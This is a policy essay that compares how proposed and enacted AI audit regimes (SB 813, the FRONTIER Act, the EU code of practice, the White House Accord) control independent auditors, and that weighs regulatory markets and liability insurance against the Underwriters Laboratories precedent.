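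An early version of California's SB 813 offered much more: a shield against claims for harm for developers that met an accredited body's standards. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that a shield encourages a company to do only what earns the shield. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $3 million of harm to other people. A developer that had to pay for the harm would take the precaution, but one with a complete shield would do so only if its certifier insisted.

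Governor Newsom signed a weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September, after Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. The law does not require companies to hire an IVO. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Under this wording, the fact that an audit took place is relevant whatever it found, though a court would presumably want to know the result. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, and a state agency has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for IVOs.

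The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also combines a voluntary promise with a legal benefit. Companies that sign promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, and they can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They may skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

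Few organisations can test the most capable models, so the exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator could matter a great deal. The company runs the search and initially decides who is qualified, so it has some room to reject evaluators it doesn't want. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and the developer can't dismiss them.

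The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed it in September, promising internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In December the six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could therefore meet the year-end deadline by signing a contract.

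The table compares who would control the auditors under each measure. A dash marks a gap in the comparison.

| Measure | Latest status | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses or approves | Who can dismiss or disqualify the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee in September | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | Commerce Department | The department can revoke a licence; the bill doesn't expressly stop a developer from switching |
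| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | — | — | No body named | — |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law | Company that volunteers | Typically the company | Department of Consumer Protection | — |
| California's SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | Company that volunteers | The company may, but not according to the result | Government Operations Agency | The agency can end the designation; the company can switch |
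| EU code of practice | In use by companies that signed it | Developer | Not fixed | Nobody | Developer |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | Company | Company | Nobody | Company |

Licensing thus removes incompetent or corrupt auditors but doesn't necessarily protect honest ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that wrote a harsh report could keep its licence and still lose its client to a rival. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write rules on conflicts of interest, which could require long contracts or restrict dismissals. It also requires Congress's auditors to report every year on how independent IVOs are. The bill bans pay that depends on the result only for the annual compliance audit, so the department should extend the ban to IVOs.

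Auditors have complained about the Accord's lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a demanding auditor or the firm that designed its controls. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that careful auditors need rules to stop careless ones from undercutting them. Both articles come from people whose firms sell audits and would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but their complaint fits what happened in Gujarat, where low fees encouraged auditors to skip the work.

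Kalkar and colleagues criticise the American measures for concentrating on catastrophic risks from a few developers' models and neglecting what deployers need to know. They also propose letting an independent verification organisation (IVO) conclude that it had too little evidence to judge. Any of these laws would benefit from this rule, because a developer could no longer avoid a bad result by withholding records.

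### The case for private regulators

The idea behind IVOs owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who set it out with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government revokes the licences of those whose clients miss the target.

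Hadfield argues that legislators and officials know less about AI than developers do, and that detailed rules can be out of date before they take effect. Companies that regulate themselves know the technology but don't answer to the public. A regulatory market, Hadfield argues, would let elected governments set the goal and give specialists a reason to improve the methods. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing a single testing method into law.

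This approach should work best when the government can measure the outcome. A regulator of driverless cars could count injuries per million miles and soon learn which private regulator's clients crashed most often. A record without catastrophes reveals much less. Suppose the government allows each developer a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, but a lax IVO lets its five clients run a risk of 1%. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in ten years is

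$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%.$$

The IVO would probably look successful throughout the decade, even though its clients were ten times as dangerous as the law allowed. The government would have to judge the IVO's methods instead of waiting for results, and that takes technical knowledge that governments lack.

This is one of Weil's two main objections to IVOs. The other is that developers would choose and pay the IVOs, so competition would reward leniency, as it did among credit rating agencies. Licensing is supposed to prevent this, but a public body that could police IVOs would need expertise and the independence to resist powerful companies. Weil argues that if the government had such a body, it would have much less reason to use IVOs.

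The second part of this argument is overstated. Checking a sample of an IVO's work, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat, takes fewer experts than assessing every developer from scratch. The FRONTIER Act lets the government order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, so a small expert staff could direct repeat checks without doing them all itself. But IVOs would still be under pressure to please clients, and the checks would work poorly if the officials in charge were not independent.

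Recent events make that independence doubtful. The bill puts a new Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint, in charge of licensing IVOs. In November, officials at the Commerce Department's existing AI centre had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the White House wanted a favoured company's model released, it could pressure whoever licensed the company's IVO.

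The bill also gives IVOs an incentive to protect themselves. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified proves too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This should discourage IVOs from hiding faults, but it also gives them a reason to recommend a remedy for every possible fault, so they can later show that they gave a warning. A developer given a long list of recommendations may then miss the few that matter. Officials could reduce this problem by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations and by checking afterwards whether the ranking was sensible.

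### Would insurers be better judges?

Weil proposes making developers buy liability insurance and letting insurers do the checking. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure insurers could pay claims. An insurer could hire its own specialists or an independent evaluator, charge more for models that were hard to assess, and require safety improvements as a condition of cover. It would reassess the risk after significant changes, such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights.

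An insurer would lose far more than an auditor from a serious mistake. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% annual chance of causing $1 billion of insured damage. The insurer's expected loss is $5 million a year. An IVO that would lose a $20 million licence if the damage occurred has an expected loss of only $100,000 a year. The FRONTIER Act would widen this gap by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over the catastrophic risks of models they had assessed, except in cases of deliberate misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

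Small evaluators may not take the job without this protection, because one lawsuit after a catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But it also removes a reason to be careful. A cap on damages would be a compromise, since an IVO would still lose money if it were negligent but would know the most it could lose.

Weil expects competition between insurers to produce accurate prices, because an insurer that charges too little must eventually pay for it. But when losses are rare, that can take many years. An insurer that charged $3 million a year for the $5 million risk would undercut its rivals, collect $30 million over ten years and have a 95% chance of paying no claims in that time. Its managers might collect their bonuses and leave before a loss occurred. Capital rules can reduce this danger by requiring insurers to hold enough money to cover the claim, but the officials who set those rules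 need their own estimate of the risk. Weil's claim that the government wouldn't need to judge which models are safe therefore seems too optimistic, except for frequent, modest losses.

Catastrophes too large to insure are a harder problem. Suppose there is a 0.1% annual chance that a model causes $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer can pay at most $5 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $5 million, so its financial incentive to prevent the catastrophe reflects just 0.5% of the expected damage. Making the developer liable for the rest changes little, because the developer would go bankrupt too.

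Weil accepts that insurance can't solve this problem and suggests several additions:

- All leading developers could share the cost when one of them causes a catastrophe, as operators of American nuclear reactors do after an accident. This would raise more money and give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety.
- The government could pay part of the largest losses, as it does under American terrorism insurance. That scheme limits total payments to $100 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the estimated $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States.
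- Courts could punish near misses. If one in 10,000 incidents of some kind would become a $1 trillion catastrophe, damages of $100 million for each incident would make the developer bear the expected cost while it could still pay.
- Insurers could have to publish their risk assessments and answer for false ones, while public officials watched the risks that premiums don't cover.

The penalty for near misses is attractive because courts can impose it before a catastrophe happens. But a court would have to estimate the chance that an incident could have become much worse. If it thought the chance was one in a million, the damages would be only $1 million. Sharing costs doesn't require a court to make such an estimate before a catastrophe, but it can make each company less careful, because the others would pay most of its bill.

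Weil's best reply is that many precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. Better containment might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and it could also stop a more dangerous model from escaping. An insurer worried about the smaller loss would demand better containment anyway. This doesn't apply to every precaution. Testing whether a model could help someone make a new pathogen is expensive and may not reduce common claims. An insurer would have little reason to pay for the test, so a government or an IVO would still have to require it.

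A small market for insurance-linked checks already exists. Desai describes a joint offering from an American accountants' association and AIUC, a specialist AI insurer, that combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. These checks are voluntary, so the companies most worried about a bad result can avoid them, which they could not do if insurance were compulsory.

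### What Underwriters Laboratories shows

Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American certifier whose mark appears on billions of products. Manufacturers choose and pay UL, yet people trust it. Weil thinks UL's history supports insurance instead. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was dangerous because they paid when buildings burned. On this reading, UL earned its reputation while it answered to insurers, who lost money when it made mistakes.

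Weil attributes UL's later success to buyers, who demand honest tests because they are usually the ones a product could hurt. A rogue AI agent, by contrast, may attack a company that neither made nor bought it. The difference is real but smaller than Weil suggests, because a faulty heater can also burn down the neighbours' homes, and most buyers know nothing about how UL tests heaters.

The law also helps to keep UL in business. American workplace-safety rules require many electrical products to be approved by a government-recognised laboratory, and UL is one of several that manufacturers can choose from, much as AI developers would choose among IVOs. UL's success despite this competition is some evidence against Weil's claim that competing for paying clients leads to leniency. But IVOs may not do as well as UL, because product testers have advantages that AI evaluators mostly lack. They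 use detailed published standards, another laboratory can repeat their tests on an identical unit, and inspectors can visit the factory to check that the product hasn't changed.

UL's early backers also saw many fires. An insurer that had covered thousands of burnt buildings could learn which wiring caused the fires and correct a test that had passed it. Insurers could learn in the same way from small failures of AI agents, such as deleted files or mistaken payments, which happen often enough to produce data. They could not use this method to learn which models might cause a catastrophe, because the first claim they could learn from might exceed their capital.
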